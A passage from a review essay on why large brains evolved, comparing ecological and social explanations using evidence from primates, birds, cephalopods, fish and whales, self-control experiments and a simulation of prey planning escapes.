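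Their other explanation is that eating fruit demands a large brain. Primate ancestors may have evolved large brains while eating fruit, and selection may then have kept those brains large only in lineages that continued to eat it. A lineage that switched to leaves no longer needed the same abilities and could use the energy for digestion. In this case foraging explains why large brains persist, even though no living fruit-eater's brain has grown recently. A comparison that looks only for increases in brain size would miss this effect.

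It is hard to choose between these explanations using the primate family tree. If the ancestors of monkeys and apes already ate fruit, most later dietary changes in that branch were shifts away from fruit, so there are few examples of a lineage starting to eat it.

Leaf-eaters' brains may not have shrunk at all. The model uses only living species, so it can estimate how the trends in two groups differ but not the absolute trend in either. The estimated difference would be the same if brains had grown in both groups, but more slowly in leaf-eaters. Fossils of early leaf-eaters would be a better test.

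Powell and colleagues found a significant effect of diet only when they defined leaf-eaters as species with clear physical adaptations for eating leaves, and the best model from Grabowski and colleagues also uses this strict definition. If leaf-eaters had smaller brains because leaves are easy to find, any species that ate mostly leaves should have a smaller brain, regardless of its gut. The pattern fits the constraint reading better, although species without the adaptations may also eat more fruit or have switched to leaves more recently.

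Leaves could limit brain size simply by supplying less energy. The result of Navarrete and colleagues does not rule this out, because they tested whether gut tissue and brain tissue compete for energy. Leaf-eating also takes time. Dunbar notes that monkeys that ferment leaves in the stomach have to stop feeding once it is full and can do nothing else while they digest.

### Do larger-brained fruit-eaters forage better?

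If richer diets demand larger brains, larger brains should help animals find fruit. Hirsch, Kays and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter foragers do not forage smarter*, tested this on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, where four fruit-eating mammals depend on the same tree, *Dipteryx oleifera*, for part of the year. Two are monkeys (capuchins and spider monkeys) and two are smaller-brained members of the raccoon family (kinkajous and coatis).

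The trees have conspicuous pink and purple flowers, so the researchers could map nearly all of them from drones. They fitted animals with collars that recorded position every four minutes and movement every minute, and analysed data from 42 of the animals over two fruiting seasons. *Dipteryx* made up between 76% and 99% of the fruit in each species' diet. The researchers measured path efficiency as the time an animal was active in *Dipteryx* trees divided by the distance it travelled that day.

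The last column below divides each species' average active time by its average distance, a rougher measure than the one the researchers modelled. Relative brain size is the encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with the size expected for a mammal of the same body mass.

| Species | Brain mass (g) | Relative brain size | Distance per day (km) | Active time in trees per day (min) | Active minutes per km |
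|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchin | 70 | 4.16 | 3.5 | 83 | 24 |
| Spider monkey | 105 | 2.93 | 3.1 | 119 | 39 |
| Kinkajou | 33 | 1.87 | 2.9 | 76 | 26 |
| Coati | 44 | 1.16 | 3.5 | 138 | 39 |

The monkeys were not significantly more efficient. The coati, which had the smallest relative brain size, did about as well as the spider monkey and better than the capuchin. The four species averaged about 4 to 12 tree visits a day, compared with fewer than one in simulated random paths.

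Hirsch and colleagues considered whether a clever animal might feed efficiently until it was full and then spend the rest of the day on something else. They repeated the analysis for the first two and four hours of each animal's active period, when it was hungriest. All the species were more efficient then, but the monkeys still had no advantage. The researchers also cite work by Charles Janson, who found that capuchins followed fairly efficient routes by using simple decision rules and showed no sign of advanced route planning.

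The study's evidence is too limited to refute a key assumption of the fruit-diet hypothesis, although the researchers say it does. The study covers two monkeys and two members of the raccoon family, so it essentially compares two lineages, which also differ in how they move, handle fruit and digest it. A coati walks on the ground, while a capuchin climbs and leaps, so they use different amounts of energy to travel a kilometre. The amount of food an animal gets per active minute in a tree also varies.

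The test also left out much of the problem Milton described. During the study, most of the fruit came from one tree species, so the animals had less need to predict which of many species would ripen next. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that larger brains may help with timing visits or extracting hidden food rather than choosing routes. Their evidence counts against the idea that monkeys need large brains to travel efficiently between known fruit trees, but it has little bearing on the other ways a richer diet might demand a larger brain.

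A study of baboons gives some support to the idea that richer diets demand larger brains. Stuart Altmann compared the diets of six yearling females with the best diet available to them, and found that the females whose diets were closer to it lived longer and had more offspring (summarized by Dunbar and Shultz). Foraging well therefore seems to matter for reproduction. But the study does not show that the better foragers had larger brains, and six animals is a very small sample.

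### What happens when rich food is easy to find?

Ideally, researchers would compare lineages that gained a rich food supply without having to become better at finding food, but clean cases are rare. Cooking, for example, raises the energy yield of food, but people have to control fire first. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* argues that great apes cannot support both a very large body and more brain neurons, because raw food yields few calories and feeding time is limited. On this account, extra calories would allow a larger brain even if obtaining them took no extra thought. However, the argument doesn't explain why an ape's brain would grow once its diet could support a larger one.

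Help with raising young is another possible test, since a mother needs less energy of her own when helpers carry or feed her infants. Isler and van Schaik count such help as a "booster", which makes it easier to meet the energy needs of a larger brain. Yet Dunbar and Shultz point out that marmosets and tamarins, whose males take an active part in rearing young, have smaller brains than expected. A mother can use the saved energy to have more offspring instead, so this doesn't refute the constraint reading. But it shows that spare energy is not enough to produce a large brain, which must also bring some benefit that makes it the best use of that energy.

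### Causes, constraints and consequences

In their 2017 review, Dunbar and Shultz use this point to divide the proposed explanations into causes, constraints and consequences. A cause is a selection pressure that makes a larger brain worth having. A constraint is a limit, such as the energy supply, that a species has to overcome before it can evolve a larger brain. A consequence is something a large brain makes possible later.

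In this account, large brains evolved because animals needed to live in larger groups for protection from predators, and the energy supply limited how large brains could become. Clever foraging is partly a by-product of the large brain, and it also helps supply the energy the brain needs.

Diet can predict brain size better than group size does even if finding food wasn't what caused larger brains to evolve. If diet limits brain size, that constraint can account for most of the differences between species even when they all face the same social pressure. In the toy calculation, every species could have the same a while c varied with diet.

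But the three headings don't determine which explanation belongs under each. Someone who favours the ecological hypothesis could use them to argue that fruit-finding caused brains to grow and that larger groups were a consequence. Dunbar and Shultz need independent evidence for their arrangement, and part of their evidence is a list of six findings that any explanation must cover. Three of these concern social life: the correlation between brain size and group size, the bonded groups of primates, and the large brains of pair-bonded birds and mammals. They reject foraging explanations partly because these don't explain why primates form bonded groups, but a theory about finding food was never meant to explain that.

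Their treatment of clever foraging is also hard to defend. They suggest that foraging skill is better understood as a way to meet a large brain's energy needs than as a cause of its evolution. But if a monkey with a slightly larger brain finds more food and so raises more young, selection favours the larger brain because it improves foraging, even if the extra food also meets the brain's energy needs. Foraging could be just a way to meet those needs only if the better diet came from something other than the larger brain, such as a change in habitat or digestion.

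The framework makes the social hypothesis harder to refute in practice, because supporters can treat a link between diet and brain size as the effect of a constraint. Dunbar and Shultz also object to several studies whose results count against the social explanation. They say these studies make a category mistake by comparing social group size with a variable of a different kind, such as body weight or problem-solving ability. The objection has some merit, since a statistical comparison of a cause and a constraint may not identify the cause. But discounting those studies does not provide evidence for the social hypothesis.

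The hypothesis can still be proved wrong if its supporters say in advance which social trait should matter. They would then have to explain lineages in which that trait increased and energy was plentiful but brains did not grow, or in which brains grew without an increase in the trait. Isler and van Schaik mention two possible cases: orang-utans, which are semi-solitary but have large brains, and hyenas, which live in complex groups but apparently did not evolve larger ones. They suggest that young orang-utans benefit from long contact with their mothers and that hyenas are too intolerant of one another to learn much socially. Both suggestions are plausible, but they attribute large brains to learning from companions rather than managing them.

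## What do birds and other animals show?

The two hypotheses are hard to separate in primates because some of the most important changes may have happened only once. Birds offer many more cases. They live in nearly every climate on land, their social lives range from solitary to cooperative, and some species have very large brains for their body size. Among other animals, the most useful are those that face one proposed pressure but little of the other, such as octopuses, which mostly live alone.

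### The cognitive buffer hypothesis

Many bird studies test a version of the ecological-intelligence hypothesis called the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which proposes that large brains evolved because they help animals survive when conditions change. For example, when winter removes a bird's only food, the bird may starve unless it can quickly learn to eat something else or search elsewhere. If the hypothesis is right, brains should be larger where the food supply varies more. But the opposite is also plausible, because a brain needs energy all year and a large one could need more than a lean season provides.

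In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) measured brain volume by filling 4,744 museum skulls from 1,217 species with lead shot. To approximate the food supply, they used 15 years of satellite data on how green the vegetation was and how long snow lay on the ground. Their main models covered the 835 species that stay in one region all year.

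Brains were larger for a given body size where greenness varied more between seasons or between years, and where snow lasted longer. These conditions tend to occur together, so the researchers combined them into two scores. The first describes general variation and rises towards the poles, while the second mostly describes variation between years at lower latitudes, such as occasional droughts. An increase of one standard deviation goes with a brain about 4% larger for the first score and about 2% larger for the second. Together the two scores explain only about 4% of the variation in brain size that body size leaves unexplained.

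The relation is stronger in some groups, accounting for 44% of the variation in owls and 19% in woodpeckers and their relatives, though these samples contain only 21 and 31 species. Migrants show no such relation, which makes sense because they leave before winter. They also have smaller brains than residents, and the farther they travel, the smaller their brains. Migrants may have less need for flexible behaviour, or long flights may use energy that a larger brain would require, so the finding fits both the demand and the constraint explanations.

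Galliformes, the order that includes chickens and grouse, are an exception: their brains are, if anything, smaller in more variable places. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* (Fristoe and Botero, 2019) investigated such exceptions using 1,280 resident species. In most of the world, relative brain size follows a bell curve. In the coldest and least predictable climates, very large and very small brains are both more common than expected, and medium-sized ones are almost absent.

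Nearly all the small-brained birds in these climates can survive winter on buds, twigs, conifer needles and similar plant material, which is easy to find even in snow but requires a large gut to digest. They also tend to have big bodies, which lose less heat and store more fat, and to produce many young, so their populations recover quickly after a bad year. Fristoe and Botero tested the pattern against random draws of individual species, so a group of close relatives such as the grouse counts several times. Still, the grouse alone show that a bird can cope with a variable environment without a large brain. If some lineages respond to harsh winters with larger brains and others with larger guts, that may help explain why the average effect is so small.

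The cognitive buffer hypothesis also predicts that large-brained birds should live longer. Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, found this correlation among 384 species. The correlation is weak support for the hypothesis, because large-brained animals grow and breed slowly, which could also explain their longer lives.

### Large brains before variable habitats

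The link between brain size and variable habitats may exist because such habitats selected for larger brains, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis proposes, or because birds that already had large brains were better at colonizing those habitats. Sayol and colleagues fitted a model in which brain size evolves towards a separate optimum for each climate, and they estimated a higher optimum for residents of temperate regions than for tropical birds. They acknowledged that this did not settle whether the larger brains evolved before or after the birds colonized variable habitats.

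In *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017) first tested whether large brains act as a buffer. They used yearly counts of 126 species of North American land birds from a volunteer survey to estimate how much each population fluctuated, after allowing for long-term trends and differences between observers. They classed habitats as variable if either temperature or rainfall was hard to predict. Small-brained species had less stable populations in more variable habitats, but large-brained species had fairly stable populations everywhere. This is better evidence for a benefit than a correlation between brain size and climate would be, although the counts cannot show that flexible behaviour kept the populations stable.

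The researchers then used the family tree of 1,288 resident species to estimate whether large brains or variable habitats came first. They classified each species as having a small or large brain and a stable or variable habitat, and estimated how often lineages had switched from one state to another. If variable habitats cause larger brains to evolve, lineages in those habitats should switch from small to large brains more often. If large brains help species colonize variable habitats, large-brained lineages should move from stable to variable habitats more often.

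They found strong evidence for the colonization explanation. Large-brained lineages moved into variable habitats at a higher rate, except under very strict definitions of "large" and "variable". Large brains did not evolve more often in variable habitats under any definition. With both cutoffs at the median, there was modest evidence that they evolved more often in stable ones. These estimates rest on many more events than the primate results. At the median cutoff, the researchers counted an average of about 102 shifts to a large brain across the tree, whereas much of the primate contrast in mating systems may come from a single event.

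The method's main weakness is that it infers ancient habitats from where living species are found today. A lineage may have evolved its large brain in a variable climate and then moved, or the climate around it may have changed. The researchers also note that the same pattern could have arisen without any colonization, if large-brained birds were the ones that survived in places that became more variable.

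Evidence from species that people have moved suggests that large brains help animals colonize new places. In *Smart Moves*, Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011) found that amphibians and reptiles with brains that were large for their body size were more likely to establish populations where people introduced them. They note the same pattern in birds and mammals. In Australasia, however, smaller-brained amphibians and reptiles did better, possibly because food is scarce there and a large brain is harder to maintain.

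If large brains usually came first, something else must explain why they evolved. Parrots, hornbills and bowerbirds all acquired large brains without any sign that their ancestors lived in particularly harsh or variable climates. Fristoe and colleagues suggest that many parrots and hornbills still face variation, because the trees they feed from bear fruit at different times and places. That would bring the explanation back to Milton's fruit puzzle. But they also warn against defining "variability" this broadly, since remembering fruit trees and surviving an unexpected winter may require quite different abilities.

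Variable habitats could still affect brain size despite these findings. Sayol and colleagues argue that a lineage would be unlikely to keep an organ that needs so much energy in a variable habitat unless it was useful there. This is a reasonable argument for why large brains persist, but the cognitive buffer hypothesis now looks doubtful as an explanation of how birds first acquired them.

### Pairs, flocks and parents

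Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, cite an earlier study that found no association between group size and brain size in birds. Comparing flock sizes is the obvious counterpart to the primate research on group size, but Hardie and Cooney consider group size a crude measure for birds, as it is for primates.

Supporters of the social explanation have therefore looked at the quality of relationships instead. Nathan Emery and colleagues wrote about the cognitive demands of social bonds in 2007, and Susanne Shultz and Robin Dunbar reported in 2010 that social bonds in birds were associated with brain size. *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses* summarizes the evidence that brains are larger in species that forage in pairs or bonded groups than in species that forage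 in large aggregations, and larger in species that live in small groups than in species that live in large ones. On this account, keeping track of one partner for years takes more thought than flying in a crowd of strangers.

The same paper also notes that other studies found no effect of foraging group structure, and that social variables may not capture how much information an animal has to deal with. The paper could not itself test long-term monogamy because almost every species in its sample was monogamous.

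Hardie and Cooney tested bonds along with several other traits in 1,886 species. They called a species solitary if the sexes met only for courtship and one parent raised the young. Species were weakly social if pairs formed for a season and then usually separated, and highly social if partners stayed together all year or usually returned to each other. They then removed each trait from the model and measured how much worse the model became, using a score (ΔAIC) that allows for the number of variables. They counted a trait as important if the score was above 2. The percentages below are converted from their estimates.

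| Trait | ΔAIC | Difference in relative brain size |
|---|---|---|
| Development at hatching | 17.9 | Smaller in species whose chicks hatch well developed |
| Foraging method | 15.3 | About 7% larger in birds that pick food off surfaces than in birds that fly out from a perch to catch it |
| Pair bond | 13.0 | About 6% smaller in weakly social species than in solitary ones; no significant difference for highly social ones |
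| Territoriality | 6.0 | About 4% larger in strongly territorial species than in non-territorial ones |
| Cooperative breeding | 1.4 | No significant difference |
| Migration | 1.0 | About 2.5% smaller in migrants than in sedentary species |
| Diet | −4.6 | No significant difference |

The result for pair bonds does not fit the social brain hypothesis, which predicts the largest brains in the species with the strongest bonds. Hardie and Cooney also cite work in which woodpecker species living in stable groups had smaller brains. They suggest that competition may matter more than cooperation. Members of a bird group are often close relatives with shared interests, whereas a territory owner has to remember boundaries and recognize intruders. This explanation would be closer to the Machiavellian version of the social hypothesis, but it relies on a small effect, and defending a territory also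 requires a good memory for places.

All the effects are small. Foraging method explains more variation than any other trait, but only 1.3%. When Hardie and Cooney repeated the analysis within 13 groups of birds, different traits mattered in different groups, and in three groups none did. The results also depend on how researchers set up the analysis. Hardie and Cooney used brain data that include lead-shot measurements from Sayol and colleagues, but they did not find the important effect of migration that Sayol and colleagues had found. Hardie and Cooney did find effects of pair bonds and territoriality, whereas Sayol and colleagues found no relation between brain size and any of their three social measures (mating system, nesting in colonies and foraging in groups).

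Development at hatching had the strongest support of all the traits in the table, which points to another explanation for the link with pair bonds. Some birds, such as chickens, can walk and feed themselves soon after hatching. Others hatch helpless, and their parents feed them while their brains grow. Griesser, Drobniak and colleagues studied 1,176 species in *Parental provisioning drives brain size in birds* (2023). They found that a combination of adult body mass, development at hatching, relative egg mass and the time parents spend feeding their young strongly predicted relative brain size.

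If large-brained chicks need months of feeding, and two parents can provide more food than one, large brains and lasting pairs will tend to occur together even if living with a partner requires no extra intelligence. Shultz and Dunbar recognized part of this connection. The title of their 2010 paper describes the link between bonds and brain size as "contingent on" changes in life history and parental investment. The chicks' need for food could also explain why Hardie and Cooney found no advantage for strong bonds, because they controlled for development at hatching. But if bonds favour large brains partly by making longer care possible, that control would hide a real effect of bonds.

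Drobniak says that bird brains began to change in size only after a major change in parental care, according to Jagiellonian University. In *Study shows clever birds need caring parents* (2023), Griesser describes long provisioning by parents as a general prerequisite for large brains. He notes that fish, amphibians and reptiles mostly provide their young with energy only through the egg and have much smaller brains than birds and mammals. Long provisioning supplies energy, as does the help that marmoset and tamarin mothers receive, but it does not explain what a large brain is for.

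### Large brains in solitary animals

Cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) are a harder test for the social explanation. For their body size, they have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates, and their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. Most live alone, reproduce once and die young. They provide little or no parental care, and many eat members of their own species.

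*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* compares the 79 species for which adult brain measurements exist. The researchers registered their predictions before the analysis, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. They used a formal model of how brains and learning evolve together to predict that brains would be larger in habitats with more food and more complex problems. They expected social life to have a weak, negative or no relation to brain size.

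The researchers used life on the seafloor, rather than in open water, as one sign of a rich and complex habitat. After allowing for body length and ancestry, species that live on or near the seafloor had brains 0.58 standard deviations larger on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 1.07. An increase of one standard deviation in body length goes with an increase of about 0.75 standard deviations in brain size. Brains were also smaller in species that live only at greater depths, where less energy is available.

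To examine social life, the researchers compared brain size in species that usually or always swim in schools with brain size in all the other species. The estimate was −0.26, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.17, so schooling species may have somewhat smaller brains or there may be no difference. The estimate was similar among only the 54 squid and cuttlefish, so the large-brained, solitary octopuses do not alone explain the result.

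The evidence on habitat is fairly indirect. Seafloor habitats generally contain more food and more kinds of prey than open water, but the researchers did not measure calories or how difficult each species' problems are. Animals on the seafloor also move and hide differently, which could affect brain size for other reasons. The 79 species are only about a tenth of all living cephalopods, and most have a single brain measurement. The researchers searched 3,933 papers for data on 115 variables, but had complete data only for habitat, depth and social life. Other possible signs of a demanding environment, such as the number of predators, gave less reliable results.

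The researchers make no causal claim, despite the paper's title. They acknowledge that large-brained cephalopods may have been better able to move into rich habitats, which is similar to what Fristoe and colleagues found in birds. The cephalopod paper's prediction about social life was also easy to satisfy, since only a clearly positive relation would have contradicted it.

Schooling is also a poor test of whether social problems favour large brains. A squid in a school may have no lasting relationship with any of its neighbours, much like a bird in a large flock. Some squid and cuttlefish deceive rivals when competing for mates. The Machiavellian hypothesis emphasizes this kind of behaviour, but a count of schooling species would miss it. Eleven species tolerate others nearby without forming schools. Their brains may be somewhat larger (0.37, interval −0.02 to 0.79), but the group is too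 small and varied to support a conclusion.

Solitary animals can also face clever opponents. Biologists have suggested that cephalopods evolved complex behaviour partly because they had to escape from fish, compete with them and hunt them. These pressures count as ecological because they come from other species, but a fish chasing an octopus responds to what the octopus does, unlike fruit that ripens whether or not a monkey visits the tree. The cephalopod evidence therefore does not separate problems posed by a passive environment from those posed by other animals.

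### More social fish, and whales in medium-sized groups

A study of wild fish gives more support to the social explanation. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (Ma, Bose and colleagues, 2025) compares two populations of *Neolamprologus brevis*, a small cichlid that shelters in empty shells in Lake Tanganyika. In one population the shells lie close together, and in the other they are usually more than ten metres apart. Comparing fish of the same species avoids many of the differences in body and ancestry that complicate comparisons between species.

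The researchers filmed 17 fish. Those in the dense shell beds had about six neighbours within 50 centimetres, compared with about one in the other population, and interacted socially about seven times as often. Both populations fed at about the same rate. The researchers then measured the brains of 43 other fish. At average body weight, brains from the dense population were about 17% larger. The telencephalon, a forebrain region involved in social decisions, was also larger relative to the rest of the brain.

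This is a large difference, but the study compares only two sites, so anything else that differs between them could be responsible, however many fish the researchers measure. For example, a dense shell bed is physically more complicated than open sand. Counting pecks at food also doesn't show how much energy a fish gets. Fish brains can change considerably in response to experience, so the fish in the dense population may have grown larger brains during their lives without any evolutionary change. Raising young from both populations in the same conditions would help to separate these explanations.

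Research on whales and dolphins suggests that group size alone can be misleading. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reports that Fox and colleagues (2017) found the largest brains in whale and dolphin species with medium-sized groups. Brains were smaller in species that live in small or loose groups and in those that form enormous gatherings. The largest-brained species also had the widest range of social behaviour. Similarly, some researchers report that bird species in groups of about 5 to 30 seem to have larger brains than solitary species or those in large flocks. One explanation is that animals in medium-sized groups know one another individually, while those in huge gatherings cannot. But less data was available on whales and dolphins than on primates, and a peak in brain size at medium group sizes does not show whether the groups caused the brains to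 grow.

In other groups, the relation between sociality and brain size disappears or reverses. The cephalopod paper cites work on African mole-rats in which solitary species had larger brains and more neurons, although differences in body size make that result hard to interpret. Among reptiles, solitary species had larger brains relative to body size than social ones. Habitat complexity did not predict brain size, so reptiles don't support the ecological explanation either.

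### Is social life necessary?

"Social" means very different things in these studies. In the cichlid study it mostly means frequent encounters with neighbours, since the fish do not form stable groups. Hardie and Cooney measure bonds by how faithful breeding partners are, and the cephalopod measure is whether a species swims in schools. None of these is the same as living in a monkey group, where an animal may have to keep track of allies, rivals and the relationships between them. The lack of a detected effect of schooling in squid is therefore weak evidence about the effect of alliances in monkeys. Likewise, larger brains in crowded cichlids are not strong evidence for the recent form of the social brain hypothesis, which emphasizes bonds.

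The word matters less when asking whether group living is necessary for a large brain. Octopuses have large brains by invertebrate standards, and none of those in the cephalopod study lives in groups. One such lineage is enough to show that a large brain can evolve without group living or lasting bonds. This conclusion does not depend on the uncertain estimates for habitat and schooling. Octopuses are a clearer example than orang-utans because most octopuses get little or no parental care, which also suggests that Griesser's prerequisite may not apply outside the vertebrates.

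Researchers can look for clever animals with almost no social life, such as the octopus, but every social animal also has to find food and avoid being eaten. Comparing species therefore cannot show that large brains can evolve without ecological problems. The octopus refutes the claim that group living is necessary for intelligence to evolve, but it does not show that ecological problems are the stronger cause in animals that live in groups.

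## Which way of life goes with better planning and self-control?

Both hypotheses assume that larger brains make animals better at solving problems. Researchers can test problem-solving directly by giving many species the same task and comparing which way of life goes with success. Most of these studies measure self-control rather than planning, because it is easier to test. Planning requires self-control, since an animal has to hold back from the obvious action while it considers another, but an animal can also hold back without planning.

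### Two tests of self-control

Evan MacLean and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2014, testing 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes their two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to get food out of an opaque tube by reaching around to the end. The researchers then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal had to keep reaching around instead of grabbing at the food it could see. In the A-not-B task, the animal learned to find food in one place, then watched someone move it to another. Searching the old place counted as an error.

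Brain volume uncorrected for body size best predicted success across species. Among primates, species that eat more kinds of food did better, but group size did not predict performance. These primate results seem, at first sight, to favour the ecological-intelligence hypothesis. One proposed reason for the link with diet is that more flexible animals can explore new foods and better ways of getting them (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025, *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*).

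The link with brain volume looked weaker once researchers tested more birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds matched the apes despite having smaller brains. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* points out that absolute brain size may therefore not be the best predictor of self-control across distantly related animals.

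The two tasks also probably don't measure self-control. Loyant and colleagues reserve the term for choices in which an animal accepts a drawback, such as a longer wait, to get something it prefers. Reaching around a tube involves no such choice, because the animal only has to stop a movement that doesn't work. *The comparative science of "self-control"* therefore rejects the claim that the 2014 results give insight into how self-control evolved.

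Tasks that are meant to measure the same ability often give inconsistent results, too. Loyant and colleagues cite several reports of this, including a study of pheasants by van Horik and colleagues. Experience could be part of the reason, since an animal that has seen transparent plastic before may do well on the cylinder task even if it is otherwise impulsive. If scores depend on the apparatus, a correlation between diet and scores on one task is weak evidence of a link between diet and self-control in general.

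### Does group size matter after all?

Dunbar and Shultz (2025) argue in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* that the 2014 study missed an effect of group size because it combined different abilities. They began with five tasks that Federica Amici and colleagues had given to seven primate species. Scores on A-not-B and on waiting for a larger reward tended to go together, while scores on the other three tasks formed a separate cluster. Dunbar and Shultz think the first two tasks measure self-control and the other three measure causal understanding, such as knowing that pushing a door will knock food off the shelf behind it.

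Dunbar and Shultz then examined 14 primate species that had done both of the 2014 tasks. A-not-B scores clustered with group size and the distance a group travels in a day, while cylinder scores clustered more with the percentage of fruit in the diet. They treat daily distance as a social measure because animals' activities become less synchronized on a long journey. Baboon groups break up more often when they are larger or travel farther. To stay with its companions, an animal sometimes has to stop feeding when they want to rest, which takes self-control.

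But daily distance also depends on how much food the group needs and where the food grows, so classifying it as social assumes part of the answer. Group size itself clustered with A-not-B about as strongly, so the result does not depend only on how daily distance is classified. More seriously, Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for shared ancestry. In the 2014 data, monkeys and apes were the only group to score significantly above chance on A-not-B, while lemurs and their relatives did not. If monkeys and apes also tend to live in larger groups and travel farther, a single ancient split could account for much of the pattern. Dunbar and Shultz reply that earlier analyses found no effect of ancestry and that their results held when they averaged the species in each genus. But averaging within genera would not remove a difference between lemurs and monkeys.

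Their explanation also fits poorly with research cited in *Motor self-regulation in goats*, which found that primates whose groups often split up and rejoin tend to have better inhibitory control. If self-control mainly served to keep a group together, we might expect the opposite.

Dunbar and Shultz conclude that strategic self-control, giving up something now for a better outcome later, seems to be unique to monkeys and apes. But other researchers rank crows and parrots with the great apes at waiting for a better reward, and Dunbar and Shultz note that cuttlefish also do well at it. They call this a foraging skill in cuttlefish, although they counted a similar task as self-control in primates. Most cuttlefish live alone, so if waiting does require self-control, an animal can have self-control without living in a group.

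The ecological explanation has problems as well. One version predicts that animals that have to extract their food or wait for it should be more patient than animals with easier diets. But *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* found that African grey parrots, which eat many foods, outperformed macaws that specialize in the seeds or fruit of particular trees. This fits the 2014 link between a broad diet and success, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that specialists need more patience. Researchers have to specify which feature of the diet matters before they can make predictions from an ecological explanation.

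### Lemurs and magpies

Loyant and colleagues found social tasks in only about 4% of the papers on inhibitory control they reviewed, so this research could easily miss a social skill. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) tested 96 lemurs from six species, using both social and nonsocial tasks. Group size and brain size don't correlate among lemurs, so the researchers could separate their effects.

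In the social task, a lemur could steal food from one of two people. One could see the food and took it away if the lemur approached, while the other could not see it. In some trials the second person had her back turned, and in others she sat in profile with the food behind her head. In the hardest trials both people faced forward, one with a headband over her eyes and the other with a headband over her mouth. Ten animals of each species completed the task.

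The lemurs chose correctly 67.5% of the time when the person had her back turned and 62.1% of the time when she sat in profile, but they were at chance with the headbands. Species that typically live in larger groups scored higher overall, by about 1.65 percentage points for each additional group member. Ring-tailed lemurs, with groups of about 16, scored 75%, while mongoose lemurs, with groups of about three, scored 55%. Group size did not predict performance on the non-social task, which tested inhibitory control. Brain size did not predict performance on either task.

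We would expect this if group living favours specialized social skills rather than general intelligence, but six species is a very small sample. The p-value for group size was 0.03 in a one-tailed test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, so a two-tailed test would give about 0.06. Without the ring-tailed lemurs, group size still predicted success when a person's back was turned but not when she sat in profile. Finding a significant relationship on the social task but not on the other also doesn't show that the two relationships differ, which would need its own test.

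The task doesn't require planning either. The lemurs' failure with the headbands suggests that they noticed which way a person was facing without working out what she could see. A simple rule, such as avoiding food in front of a face, would be enough.

In 2018 Ashton and colleagues compared individuals of one species, the Australian magpie, and found that birds from larger groups did better on cognitive tasks. Loyant and colleagues cite the study as linking inhibitory control to both problem-solving and fitness. However, a rich territory might support a larger group and more young, and its better-fed birds might also do better on the tests. Magpies in large groups may also learn more from their companions as they grow up, which would improve their scores without any evolutionary change.

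### When does planning help prey escape?

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) tested planning itself in a computer simulation. A prey animal tries to reach a refuge on a 15-by-15 grid while a predator pursues it at about 1.5 times its speed. On each turn, the predator has a 75% chance of chasing the prey and otherwise moves at random.

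Some prey planned each move, using a map of the grid and an accurate model of the predator to simulate up to 5,000 future states, which let them look about six moves ahead. Other prey acted from habit. They chose a complete route from a set of routes that planning prey had survived on, favouring those that had worked well before, and followed it to the end wherever the predator went.

The researchers added obstacles that block both movement and sight, and measured the amount of clutter by its entropy:

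H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the proportion of squares that contain an obstacle. Planning did significantly better than habit at entropies of 0.4 to 0.6, which means that obstacles filled about 8 to 15% of the squares. There was no significant difference when obstacles filled less than about 5% or between about 19% and 32%.

In open space, prey usually survived by running along the edge of the grid, so a fixed route worked as well as a plan. In dense clutter, only one or two routes were available. Planning was useful in patchy landscapes, which resemble savanna, because each move could hide or expose the prey and the best route depended on where the predator was. In Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020), MacIver compares such land to a chess board. Planning also required the prey to see far enough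 to track the predator. When the researchers limited vision to five squares or fewer, prey that planned did no better in these landscapes than prey that relied on habit and had unlimited vision.

Mugan and MacIver report that habit performed significantly worse than planning in patchy landscapes (p < 0.0001). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value does not measure how much planning helps. Results from a mixed strategy give a better idea of how often the prey needed to plan. In *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments* (Mugan and MacIver, 2019), prey used habit in enclosed areas and switched to planning in open ones. They spent 75 to 85% of their time on habit, yet their survival rate was only 9% lower than with constant planning.

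The comparison probably exaggerates the need for planning because the habits are so rigid. Real animals can learn responses that depend on the situation, such as going right when the predator is on the left. A grid of 225 squares allows at most about 50,000 combinations of prey and predator positions, so a prey that learned a good response to each could do well without imagining the future. Planning should help most in new landscapes, where the prey would have to learn new responses, but the researchers gave their prey the map in advance and took the habits from the same landscape. Their result shows that prey in patchy landscapes need to respond to the predator, which is only part of the case for planning.

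Planning also has no downside in the simulation. Mugan and MacIver note that computation time rises exponentially with the number of steps an animal looks ahead, but the predator waits while the prey plans. The prey do not reproduce or evolve, so the simulation can show where planning would help an animal survive, but not whether evolution would produce the ability to plan.

Like the fish that hunt octopuses, the simulated predator is hard to classify as either an ecological or a social problem, because it responds to its prey's moves. Mugan and MacIver expect planning to matter less when food or danger stays in one place, because an animal can work out a good route once and then repeat it from habit. In their patchy landscapes, planning was valuable because of both the terrain and the predator, so the result does not clearly favour either hypothesis. But the predator never learns, so the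 simulation has no equivalent of Humphrey's ratchet, in which each side has to become cleverer because the other does.

### General intelligence or specialized skills?

A way of life could favour planning in particular, a general ability to learn, or specialized skills such as judging who can see a piece of food. The lemur results suggest that it favours specialized skills, but guppies bred for larger brains improved at unrelated tasks, which suggests a more general ability.

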